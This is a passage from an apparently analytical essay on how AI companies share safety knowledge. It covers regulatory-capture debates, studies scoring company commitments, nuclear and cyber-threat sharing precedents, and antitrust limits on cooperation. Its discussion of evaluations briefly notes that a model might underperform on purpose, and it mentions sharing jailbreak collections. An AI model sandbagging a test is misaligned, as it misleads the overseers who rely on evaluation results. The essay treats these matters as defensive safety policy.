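Gomez also objects to a few dominant companies writing the standards for everyone while deciding how fast the technology advances, and he calls the result a cartel. He makes this argument in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which he published on 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for coordination among AI companies. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails and that the risks are real. Infocom, a Greek technology site, summarises his charge as a claim that stricter safety could be a way to keep the leaders ahead.

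Gomez's best evidence comes from finance. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it designated three rating firms. Gomez says it never published criteria for how anyone else could earn the designation. The companies whose bonds the firms graded also paid them. Twenty-five years later there were still only three designated firms, since the few others the Commission had recognised in between had disappeared through mergers. The three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. Gomez is right about the lack of published criteria, which is the part of this history that matters for AI.

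Even companies acting in good faith naturally write rules that describe what they already do, so they have to change little to comply. If governments and large customers then ask suppliers for proof of compliance, the voluntary standard becomes a condition of doing business. Newcomers have to meet a standard they had no say in, and if the evaluators and the sharing group choose their own members, newcomers may not even know how to qualify.

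Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a startup cannot. If complying with a rule costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it, while a startup with $5 million in revenue would spend all of it. The article contrasts these fixed costs with product liability, which grows with what a product does.

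People with different politics share this suspicion. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wished. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that he also told them to stop pretending they needed evaluators to police competitors who weren't at the frontier. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

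Gomez also has a commercial interest. Cohere sells models that customers run on their own systems, beyond the reach of any American supplier. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) describes a merger agreement valuing the combined company at roughly $20 billion, and a rush of enquiries after the US government cut off access to Anthropic's models in June. Cohere's sales benefit from distrust of Silicon Valley, which is a reason to check Gomez's facts but doesn't refute his argument.

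### The companies' reply

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. The fullest answer is in a post collected by the newsletter The Code and written from Anthropic's side. It says the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. It cites California's AI safety law, SB 53, as exempting companies below a $500 million threshold, and says that the testing Anthropic has advocated to the US government would be lighter for models behind the frontier. (SB 53 does keep some duties for smaller developers that train very large models.)

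The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The five principles for legislation that Amodei set out on 30 November apply to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

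These thresholds largely answer the argument about cost. The same $5 million rule would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 1 per cent of it, which is unwelcome but survivable, and the 15-person startup would pay nothing. The thresholds give less help to a company that is catching up, because it would take on all the duties at about the time it became a serious competitor. Much then depends on who decides what counts as "near" the frontier.

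The reply doesn't address Gomez's main point about who writes the rules. A company can be exempt from a standard but still get questions about it from customers, despite having had no say in writing it. Exemption can also leave small companies worse informed. If auditors visit only the largest developers, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI sends incident lessons only to its members, a startup that doesn't have to file reports won't receive any.

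The remedy in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) addresses the complaint more directly. At the summer's G7 meeting, AI executives proposed a common framework for setting standards. The commentary recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society join the process and the results can be enforced. Gomez seems to want something similar. In *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report his view that solutions will come from the public and government, in consultation with industry.

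### Independent researchers and open-model developers

An independent researcher can start using Inspect right away, but most of the other channels are set up for people with employers. The NIST consortium enrols organisations, and the Biosecurity Lab's announced partners are all organisations. A fellowship accepts individuals, but only if they can leave other work for months. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding and enough access to frontier models. That would help a testing company with a dozen staff, but it would help someone who finds jailbreaks at weekends only if the standards allowed for people without an employer.

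Much of the best-developed safety practice is designed for hosted models. Advice from OpenAI or Anthropic about monitoring customers is of little use to developers of open-weight models, whose users run the model on their own computers. They need methods that work before release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and tests of how easily somebody could remove the safeguards.

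In the summer of 2026, nearly every large AI company signed a letter supporting open-weight models, with Anthropic the main exception, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. A company that releases open-weight models can still take part in restricted sharing. Meta, for example, has released such models and belongs to the FMF. Smaller open developers are left out because they are small or foreign, or because nobody has asked them, but a flaw in their models can harm the public just as a flaw in Meta's can.

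### Researchers in countries treated as rivals

The June export controls on Anthropic's models showed how crude it can be to exclude people by nationality. The controls covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees, so for over two weeks a Canadian safety engineer in San Francisco had the same status as a Chinese military contractor. Excluding people this way would also break up existing collaborations. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has remained so, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

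Their paper examines which kinds of safety work rival states could share without unacceptable risk. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets or create an opening for sabotage. They assess four areas for these dangers. One is verification, by which they mean checking claims about AI systems rather than checking people.

| Area | Example | Judgement |
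|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Less difficult, since it mostly tests claims already made, though inspectors might see a data centre's security |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | Less difficult, since it writes down what all parties know, though states may bend standards to their own advantage |
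| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | More difficult, since a partner could use it to build harmful systems or plant a hidden way in |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking skill | More difficult, since it may reveal secrets or elicitation techniques |

Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations, because the risks vary within each area. Sharing software such as Inspect probably reveals no secrets, and tests for false or biased answers are much safer to share than tests for weapons knowledge. They also suggest developing verification tools as open-source software and rewarding people who find flaws, so that any backdoor is more likely to be found.

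The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for sharing safety measures. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A checklist for keeping test agents off the internet can likewise reduce accidents without revealing anything dangerous, but a collection of working jailbreaks can't be explained without handing over the attacks.

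The paper relies on reasoning and precedent and does not measure how much a rival learned from past cooperation. The size of the benefits is deliberately outside its scope. It is also about states, which have better ways to learn AI techniques than through a visiting student. Its conclusions can still guide how to treat an individual scientist in Beijing. She should have the same protocols, incident definitions and open test software as everyone else. Her access to weapons questions should depend on the same case-by-case check that applies to an American, plus any further legal requirements.

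### Four remedies compared

Publishing admission criteria is the easiest remedy and the one that Gomez's example of the rating firms most directly suggests. A startup that knows it needs a named security contact and a recent outside test can plan for both. Publication also exposes bad criteria, such as a minimum headcount that has no bearing on security. Impostors also learn what to forge, but a verifier can keep its methods of detecting forgeries private.

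Appeals help honest people whom the checks wrongly refused, but they also let in more malicious ones. In the earlier example, the checks refused 995 honest applicants and 47.5 malicious ones, and admitted 2.5 malicious ones. Suppose half of the refused honest applicants appeal, along with all the malicious ones. If the appeal panel admits 80 per cent of the honest appellants and 10 per cent of the malicious ones, about 400 honest people get in, and the number of malicious members rises from 2.5 to about 7. Admitting those 400 people is worth the added risk for a defensive tool on a monitored server, but clearly not for a file of jailbreaks. Appeals should therefore be generous at the lower levels of sensitivity and require new evidence at the top.

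Waiving the membership fee removes only the smallest obstacle for a 15-person startup, which also lacks the staff to read the reports and a secure place to keep them. Each new member also makes a leak more likely. Larger members would help more by paying for a secure system where small members can consult the material, or for a tester who visits them.

Sanitised versions reach the most people, including independent researchers and those in rival countries, because nobody needs approval to read them. In the invented example used earlier to compare publishing with restricted sharing, sharing a technique with a vetted group reached 40 per cent of constructive users and scored 25 when the harm from misuse was 300. Suppose a sanitised version gives everyone 60 per cent of the benefit and adds 0.05 to the chance of misuse. It scores 60 − 15 = 45. If the vetted group also gets the full version,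 and the two risks simply add up, the score is 46, so the restricted channel adds almost nothing once a good sanitised version exists.

The result depends on how much of the benefit remains after editing. If the edited version kept only 20 per cent of the benefit, it would score 5 and the vetted group would be well worth having. Lessons about procedure, such as how a test environment became connected to real systems, should remain almost intact. Exact prompts, once edited, lose most of their usefulness for training a filter. A company may be tempted to cut embarrassing material along with dangerous material, so an outside reviewer who has read the original should approve the cuts.

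## When shared knowledge changes what organisations do

A lesson that reaches every developer reduces risk only if some of them change what they do. Diffusion, the spread of a practice between organisations, has five stages: people in an organisation hear of the practice, understand it, decide to adopt it, carry it out, and keep it up when it becomes inconvenient.

The table shows one practice at each of these stages. In this example, a large developer gives a smaller one its dangerous-capability evaluation for hacking, which tests whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack.

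| Stage | What happens if it goes well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | A security engineer receives the test | The email goes to someone who has left |
| Understanding | Her team learns what a score means | They take a low score as proof of safety |
| Deciding | Managers agree to test every model before release | They decide the test costs too much |
| Carrying out | The team runs the test properly | Nobody has time to look into odd results |
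| Keeping it up | The team still runs it when a competitor is about to launch | Managers cut the test from two weeks to two days |

Losses at each stage compound. Suppose 90 per cent of organisations get through each stage except understanding, where only 20 per cent do. About 13 per cent then end up with a lasting practice. Ensuring that every organisation hears of the practice raises this to less than 15 per cent, while doubling the share that understand it raises it to 26 per cent. Restricted sharing by itself mainly increases the number of organisations that hear of a practice, so a scheme can send out far more material with very little effect on what organisations do.

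### Tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but documents don't capture. Suppose the hacking evaluation has 100 questions, and the developer adds safeguards if a model gets at least half of them right. A model gets 42 right, and a team new to the test concludes that the model needs no safeguards. An experienced evaluator reads the transcripts and notices that the model refused 40 of the questions. It got 42 of the other 60 right, which is 70 per cent, so if an attacker used a jailbreak to stop the refusals, the model might perform well above the threshold.

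The large developer could add a rule about refusals to its instructions, but the next problem will be different. A tool may have crashed halfway through, the scoring software may have rejected correct answers because of their format, or the model may have done badly on purpose. Much of an evaluator's skill is knowing which odd results to investigate, and she may not be able to write that down. The two companies could find out what the document leaves out by testing the same model separately. If one team reports 42 per cent and the other 70, they can discuss what each did differently.

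Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to use knowledge from outside. To use the hacking evaluation, the smaller developer needs engineers who can run it, a security specialist who can judge the answers, computing time, and a manager with the authority to delay a release. Organisations build this capacity mostly by doing similar work themselves, so those that already know the most tend to gain the most from what others share. A 15-person startup might get much less than a large company from the same files.

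### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Most evidence about AI companies' safety practices comes from what the companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 or later. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had released by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

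The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Four of the indicators were about sharing information.

| Indicator | Companies that met it | Share of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 | 100% |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% |
| Shares information with governments | 2 | 12.5% |

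All 16 companies got the point for belonging to a forum because they had joined the large consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that the consortium's members shared information about risks there, so joining it did not automatically earn a second point. Seven companies did get the second point, largely for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), but membership is not evidence that any particular warning was sent or used. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for governments, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

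The six FMF members were also the six highest scorers overall, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The FMF's published guidance on meeting such commitments may have contributed, but its members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to do safety work and write it up. All six were in the first group to sign. Signing early doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Inflection, the only other company in that group, scored 37 per cent, but a single company is weak evidence.

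The scores also depend on judgement. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 decisions. Companies earned about half the available points, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, which also makes it hard for a company to carry them out consistently.

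### How safety frameworks scored

A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), examined the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave the initial scores for each part, and two others reviewed all of them.

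Overall scores for the 12 companies' frameworks ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54 per cent. The frameworks are public, so any company can read its competitors' best provisions without signing an agreement, and learning about them can't be the main obstacle to adopting them.

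The gap was widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. The best governance provisions combined would score 75 per cent, while the median was 20. For risk analysis, the best combined would score only 39 per cent, and the median was 17. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has an adoption problem, since banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, while risk analysis may lack good methods to adopt. If so, sharing new research would help risk analysis more than governance, which depends more on pressure from customers, investors or the law to improve.

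Some of the best provisions may be weaker than they look. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the study counts as leading in capabilities. Smaller developers may have found better practices, or they may find it easier to promise things they don't expect to have to do soon.

One criterion scored how firmly each company committed to sharing information with other companies and governments. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90 per cent, Amazon 75, Google DeepMind 50 and OpenAI 10. Seven of the 12 got 25 per cent or less. Anthropic had specified that it would tell the US government if a model needed more than its ASL-2 level of protection, and that it would share worrying findings about weapons capabilities with bodies such as the FMF. OpenAI mentioned working with government and industry but did not specify what it would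 share. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which Stelling and colleagues disclose.)

OpenAI's 10 per cent score from SaferAI seems inconsistent with the other study, in which it was one of only two companies to earn the point for sharing with governments. OpenAI had also signed the FMF's information-sharing agreement by the time SaferAI scored it. SaferAI assessed promises in a single document, whereas Wang and colleagues counted agreements announced anywhere. Both scores can therefore be right, but neither measures how much information OpenAI shares.

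### Keeping a practice up

Both studies mainly show what companies had decided to do. The framework study also has some evidence about whether they kept to it, since two companies rewrote their frameworks during the research. In February 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may notify" them. It also released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing the model's test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk it would add compared with its competitors when it decides whether to release a model.

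Several companies have clauses of that last kind, and Stelling and colleagues warn that they link companies' standards to each other. If one company lowers its safeguards, another can point out that its own model now adds less risk by comparison, and lower its safeguards too. Weak practices can therefore spread between companies as good ones do, without anyone sharing a secret. The usual defence of these clauses is that a company that kept strict rules while its competitors ignored them might lose customers to less safe products.

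Some changes affect only the wording. A company may shorten its public framework while improving what its staff do, or realise that an earlier threshold was in the wrong place. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally and published its reasons at length, so even readers who disagreed with the decision could tell that it had been made.

Much else has changed since the two studies collected their evidence. The FMF agreement dates from March 2025, three months after the cut-off for the White House study. Many developers now have private arrangements with the US AI Safety Institute's successor, so the figure of two companies in 16 sharing with government is probably too low. In the framework study, all 12 companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic has since given METR the right to dispute its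 redactions publicly, which partly protects against such interference. California's SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a breach.

### The loss of public scrutiny

Both research teams scored public documents, so they could see little of what was shared privately. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing proof, and that it may not be free to disclose what it has exchanged with others.

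A low score is weak evidence that a company shares nothing, because companies can share warnings privately without publishing anything about it. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies share warnings privately, and 30 of those publish nothing about it. If the 50 companies that don't share also publish nothing, then 80 companies are silent, and assuming that they all share nothing would be wrong about 30 of them. A high score can overstate sharing, since a company can get credit for joining a forum without contributing anything.

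This makes it hard for legislators to decide whether they need a reporting law. They can't check, for instance, how many near misses the FMF's members have exchanged. After an accident, the public may never learn that another company had sent a warning, unless investigators can demand the documents. And researchers can't compare ways of sharing to find out which change practice, because the only account of the FMF's results comes from the FMF.

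The FMF could avoid much of this loss by publishing counts of what its members exchange. An independent inspector with access to the channel could also report whether most of the material comes from one member and whether recipients find it useful. US inspectors general already publish such information about a government scheme for sharing cybersecurity warnings (described below) without endangering anyone's network.

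### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry had a warning before the Three Mile Island accident and did not use it. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carried heat away from its reactor system. The coolant heated up and expanded, which raised the pressure. A relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close, and coolant kept escaping. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later wrote *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014). An introductory note to the paper describes the event as starting almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Davis-Besse escaped serious damage, but part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted.

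Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors, so secrecy between competitors was not an obstacle. One of its senior engineers understood the danger and warned 13 months before the accident that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning got lost inside the company. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for President Carter, found that in several important cases the companies behind Three Mile Island had failed to get enough information about safety problems, failed to analyse it properly, or failed to act on it.

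People at the supplier therefore heard and understood the lesson, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island as an instruction they could follow. A formal sharing agreement would have done little about this, because the people who had the knowledge were already free to pass it on. They needed someone responsible for deciding what to do about the warning and for telling the plants.

The commission's report of October 1979 recommended that the industry set its own standards of excellence. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from its trade association, NEI. INPO analyses events at American plants and sends the lessons to the others. It also sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect how each one is run, so operators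 who ignore a lesson can expect experienced colleagues to ask why. The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's assessments into account, which gives owners a financial reason to do well.

Training changed too. A year after the accident, an INPO spokesman told Time's *Energy* that the industry had previously trained people to run plants "as if they always ran correctly", and that trainees now had to practise handling problems. Such practice can pass on some of the tacit knowledge that a written warning leaves out. AI companies could do the same by rehearsing incidents with their engineers. In its framework, NVIDIA promises regular safety drills, which helped it earn the highest score for handling emergencies in the SaferAI study.

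It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the later improvement in nuclear safety. The government regulator was also investigating the accident and changing its own rules then, and both of these descriptions of the reforms come from the industry. The case is therefore better evidence of how a warning can fail than of which reforms improved safety.

### The US government's automated threat sharing

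In 2016 the US government began automatically sharing cyber threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address. The Automated Indicator Sharing programme, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), passes them between government agencies, companies and others within moments, for free. The figures in the table come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

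| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation in the programme fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The number of indicators shared collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had been sharing about 9 million, stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity company joined that March and contributed more than 4 million indicators to each of the programme's two main collections. All other participants together seem to have supplied no more than about 2.3 million. The 2024 total alone is therefore a poor measure of the programme's health.

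The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on recruitment. In 2024 the office found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that contribute data, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. But organisations that found the warnings valuable shouldn't have needed much persuading to stay, and evidence suggests that many did not find them valuable.

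The DHS inspector general's staff interviewed eight participants for *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). The participants generally complained that the information was not consistently useful and that most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. An address might arrive with no explanation of why it was dangerous or whether attackers still used it. Some indicators were false alarms, which could lead an organisation to block harmless traffic.

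Absorptive capacity affected both receiving and contributing information. Some agencies could filter out unreliable indicators, while others lacked the expertise or tools to do so. Smaller agencies and companies could write up an attack and email the report, but they lacked the staff to convert it into the format the automated system required. CISA was also short of staff. It had shut down the dashboard that counted indicators, and the inspector general couldn't verify its claim that the number had risen by 162 per cent between 2019 and 2020.

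Poor content doesn't fully explain why participation fell when it did, because the inspector general had found the same problems in 2017 and 2018, when participation was growing. Organisations may have joined expecting useful indicators and left after using them. Some may also have found another way to get the indicators. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), compiled by the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies, found that one Treasury security centre got CISA's indicators through an outside service instead of the programme. Such users still receive the indicators but aren't counted as participants.

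In March 2022 CISA introduced a new version of the programme, with more room for context and a score showing whether other evidence supported an indicator, but participation kept falling the following year. Later reports on quality were mixed. Inspectors judged that most agencies had received information in good time, but the Treasury centre said that some arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Department of Energy reported that companies were tired of the number of indicators. In 2025 private participants told the inspector general that the programme was useful, but only 10 of the 135 organisations contacted had replied, and those that had already left the programme would not have been among them.

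### Which features of the two cases exist in AI

Several features of the nuclear system were missing from the cybersecurity programme, and the table compares both with AI.

| Feature | Nuclear power after 1979 | Automated threat sharing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of what recipients do | Teams visit every plant | None of private recipients | Beginning at a few companies |
| Money at stake | Insurance | None, and members can leave freely | Small fines in California |
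| Usable content | Analysed events with recommendations | Often no context | Hard to judge from outside |
| Capacity to use it | Trained operators and specialist staff | Weak in small organisations | Strong in the largest companies only |

Two cases aren't enough to establish which of these features matters most. The nuclear industry got several of them at once, and it also had a powerful regulator and the memory of a frightening accident. Inspection still seems the most promising for AI, because it covers the later stages of diffusion that sharing doesn't reach.

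AI companies have some outside review. METR has had access to Anthropic, and the signatories of the White House accord have promised outside audits. But these reviews vary in what they cover. In the framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic limited its roughly yearly outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and seven of the 12 companies said nothing about internal audit. An INPO-style inspector would also ask a company which warnings it had received in the past year and what its engineers had changed as a result. There is no public evidence that anyone asks AI companies these questions.

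AI developers face little financial pressure by comparison. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in more than the maximum SB 53 fine every hour. AI developers also appear to have no mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's. Insurers would need to estimate how often AI systems cause serious harm, but so far there have been few large losses to base an estimate on. An insurer could still offer a discount to a developer that passes an outside inspection, as home insurers may do for houses with burglar alarms.

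AI safety sharing probably has its best chance of avoiding the cybersecurity programme's mistakes in providing content that recipients can use. A recipient can run a collection of jailbreaks against its own model the same day and see which ones work. A description of a near miss is harder to use, because the recipient has to work out whether its own systems have the same weakness. If the description omits the cause, it would be as little use to engineers as an internet address with no explanation.

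Competition may be the most important difference between the nuclear and AI industries. American electric companies in 1979 mostly sold power in their own territories, so they could help one another's plants without losing many customers. They also had reason to fear one another's accidents, which could turn the public and the regulator against nuclear power as a whole. AI developers compete for the same customers and can gain business from a competitor's accident. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, other companies remained free to sell theirs. A disaster that led to restrictions on the whole industry could change this, but AI companies would then be learning after an accident, as the nuclear industry did.

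The FMF could borrow the most useful part of the nuclear system without waiting for an accident or a new law. It could require each warning to include a test the recipient can run, and require the recipient to reply within, say, 14 days with the result, the name of the person responsible and any change she has made. A warning like the one at Babcock & Wilcox would then be harder to lose. The replies would not prove that a company keeps the change once a rival is about to launch a better model, so somebody would have to repeat the test six months later.

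## Laws that limit or protect sharing between rivals

If the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had to test one another's warnings and report what they changed, engineers at competing companies would be in regular contact about their products. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) exists partly to limit such contact. When two companies agree to hold back a product, customers have less choice, even if the companies do it for safety. Even if they only reveal their plans to each other, they may compete less hard, because each knows it need not hurry.

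### How the law treats agreements and exchanges

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts apply it in two main ways. They usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output "per se", without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, and state attorneys general and private companies can also sue. Private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses.

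Courts generally apply the rule of reason when companies exchange information that isn't part of an agreement. They look at what the companies exchanged and how few competitors the market has. An exchange can also be evidence of a secret agreement between the companies.

Under the rule of reason, courts mainly consider effects on competition, so a safety motive is of limited help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. AI developers would therefore do better arguing that sharing improves their products than arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

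The table ranks four exchanges between AI developers by legal risk. The ranking is a judgement based on general principles, since no court appears to have ruled on any of these exchanges.

| Exchange | What a competitor learns | Likely treatment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak report | A weakness that its own model may share | Rule of reason, with a clear benefit to customers | Low |
| A shared test method | How to measure a danger | Rule of reason, but riskier if members agree to shun companies that don't use it | Low to moderate |
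| A planned release date | When it will face a new product | Rule of reason, but possible evidence of an agreement on timing | High |
| An agreement to delay training | That nobody will get ahead during the delay | Possibly illegal per se, as a restriction on output | Highest |

One email can contain both safety information and commercial plans. Suppose an engineer warns a competitor about a jailbreak and adds that her company will fix it before its next model launches on 14 March. The competitor needs the warning but not the launch date, so the engineer should delete the date.

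Sending the information through an intermediary such as the FMF doesn't remove the risk. In February 2026 Britain's competition authority began investigating whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) also describes two American appeal court rulings on pricing software, both of which depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Sharing jailbreaks is very different from sharing hotel prices, but an intermediary that also collected release plans would be closer to these cases.

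European Union law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so the European Commission can act against an exchange of information without proving that the companies had a formal agreement. The EU exempts some cooperation that benefits consumers, including certain joint research. An American waiver would not bind the Commission, which could still investigate an arrangement that was lawful in the United States.

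### Felstead's analysis and proposed reforms

Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports, testing one another's models and jointly developing models for safety tests are unlikely to cause serious antitrust problems. He is more worried about a coordinated pause, in which several developers stop work when one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. He examines four versions of this scheme, which Alaga and Schuett proposed.

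If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as a per se illegal restriction on output. Each company could instead sign a separate agreement with the same auditor, promising to pause when the auditor reports a failure at any of them. This has much the same effect as a joint contract, but an independent auditor using objective tests would give the companies a better argument that the rule of reason applies. If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

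Felstead argues that companies avoid even lawful cooperation because they can't be sure how enforcers will see it. The table sets out his main proposals.

| Reform | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Protect safety pauses under a law that already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research | The present law excludes restrictions on output and requires a contract |
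| Copy the antitrust exemption for cybersecurity | Make exchanges about serious AI risks lawful | Congress must pass it |
| Issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Tell companies which safety work the agencies would accept | Private plaintiffs could still sue, and a later administration could change the policy |
| Use the Justice Department's business reviews | Give companies an answer about a specific plan | The department can decline to answer or later change its mind |

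The research law also lets companies that notify the government limit their potential damages to a plaintiff's actual losses. If a plaintiff lost $100 million, the company would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. But a researcher who finds a flaw and wants to call a competitor the same day can't wait for lawyers to draft a joint research contract.

The guidelines would replace a set that the agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. Under the old guidelines, the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful if the participants' combined market share was no more than 20 per cent, or, for research, if at least three independent efforts could substitute for theirs. Felstead recognises that these limits would do little for the leading AI developers, because they are large and there are few of them. New guidelines would need a test based on what the companies share.

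The evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation comes mostly from the companies and people close to them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites off-the-record discussions in which staff at leading developers often blame their lawyers' caution. It also cites testimony by the FMF's director, Chris Meserole, that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter adversarial distillation, though they had discussed how to identify it. This evidence is specific and believable, but the same members have exchanged jailbreaks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, without an antitrust exemption. Legal uncertainty seems to deter companies from acting jointly much more than from sharing technical warnings.

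### The September 2026 dispute over a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for an exception to the limits on cooperation between competitors. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". His larger aim was to slow the development of AI, which one company can't do alone without falling behind the others.

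OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, did not think the companies needed a waiver to talk about safety. He said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and compared this with aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In his view, the regulations would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let the established companies cooperate without that new competition. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez of Cohere also objected to the exemption, as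 part of his complaint that a few large companies were writing the rules.

Amodei and Lehane contradict each other less directly than it first appears. Lehane was talking about safety discussions, which are near the low-risk end of the scale. Amodei also asked for a waiver only for conversations, but coordinating a slowdown would eventually require the companies to agree on dates or limits. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than a waiver for conversations.

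Ferguson's suspicion is more convincing when an exemption is combined with regulation than when it stands alone. If only the three leading companies delayed their next models, their competitors would have time to catch up. Most of the harm would fall on the leaders' customers, who would wait longer for better products. An exemption would protect the leaders from competitors mainly if regulation also slowed the companies behind them, or if the leaders used their safety meetings to exclude others.

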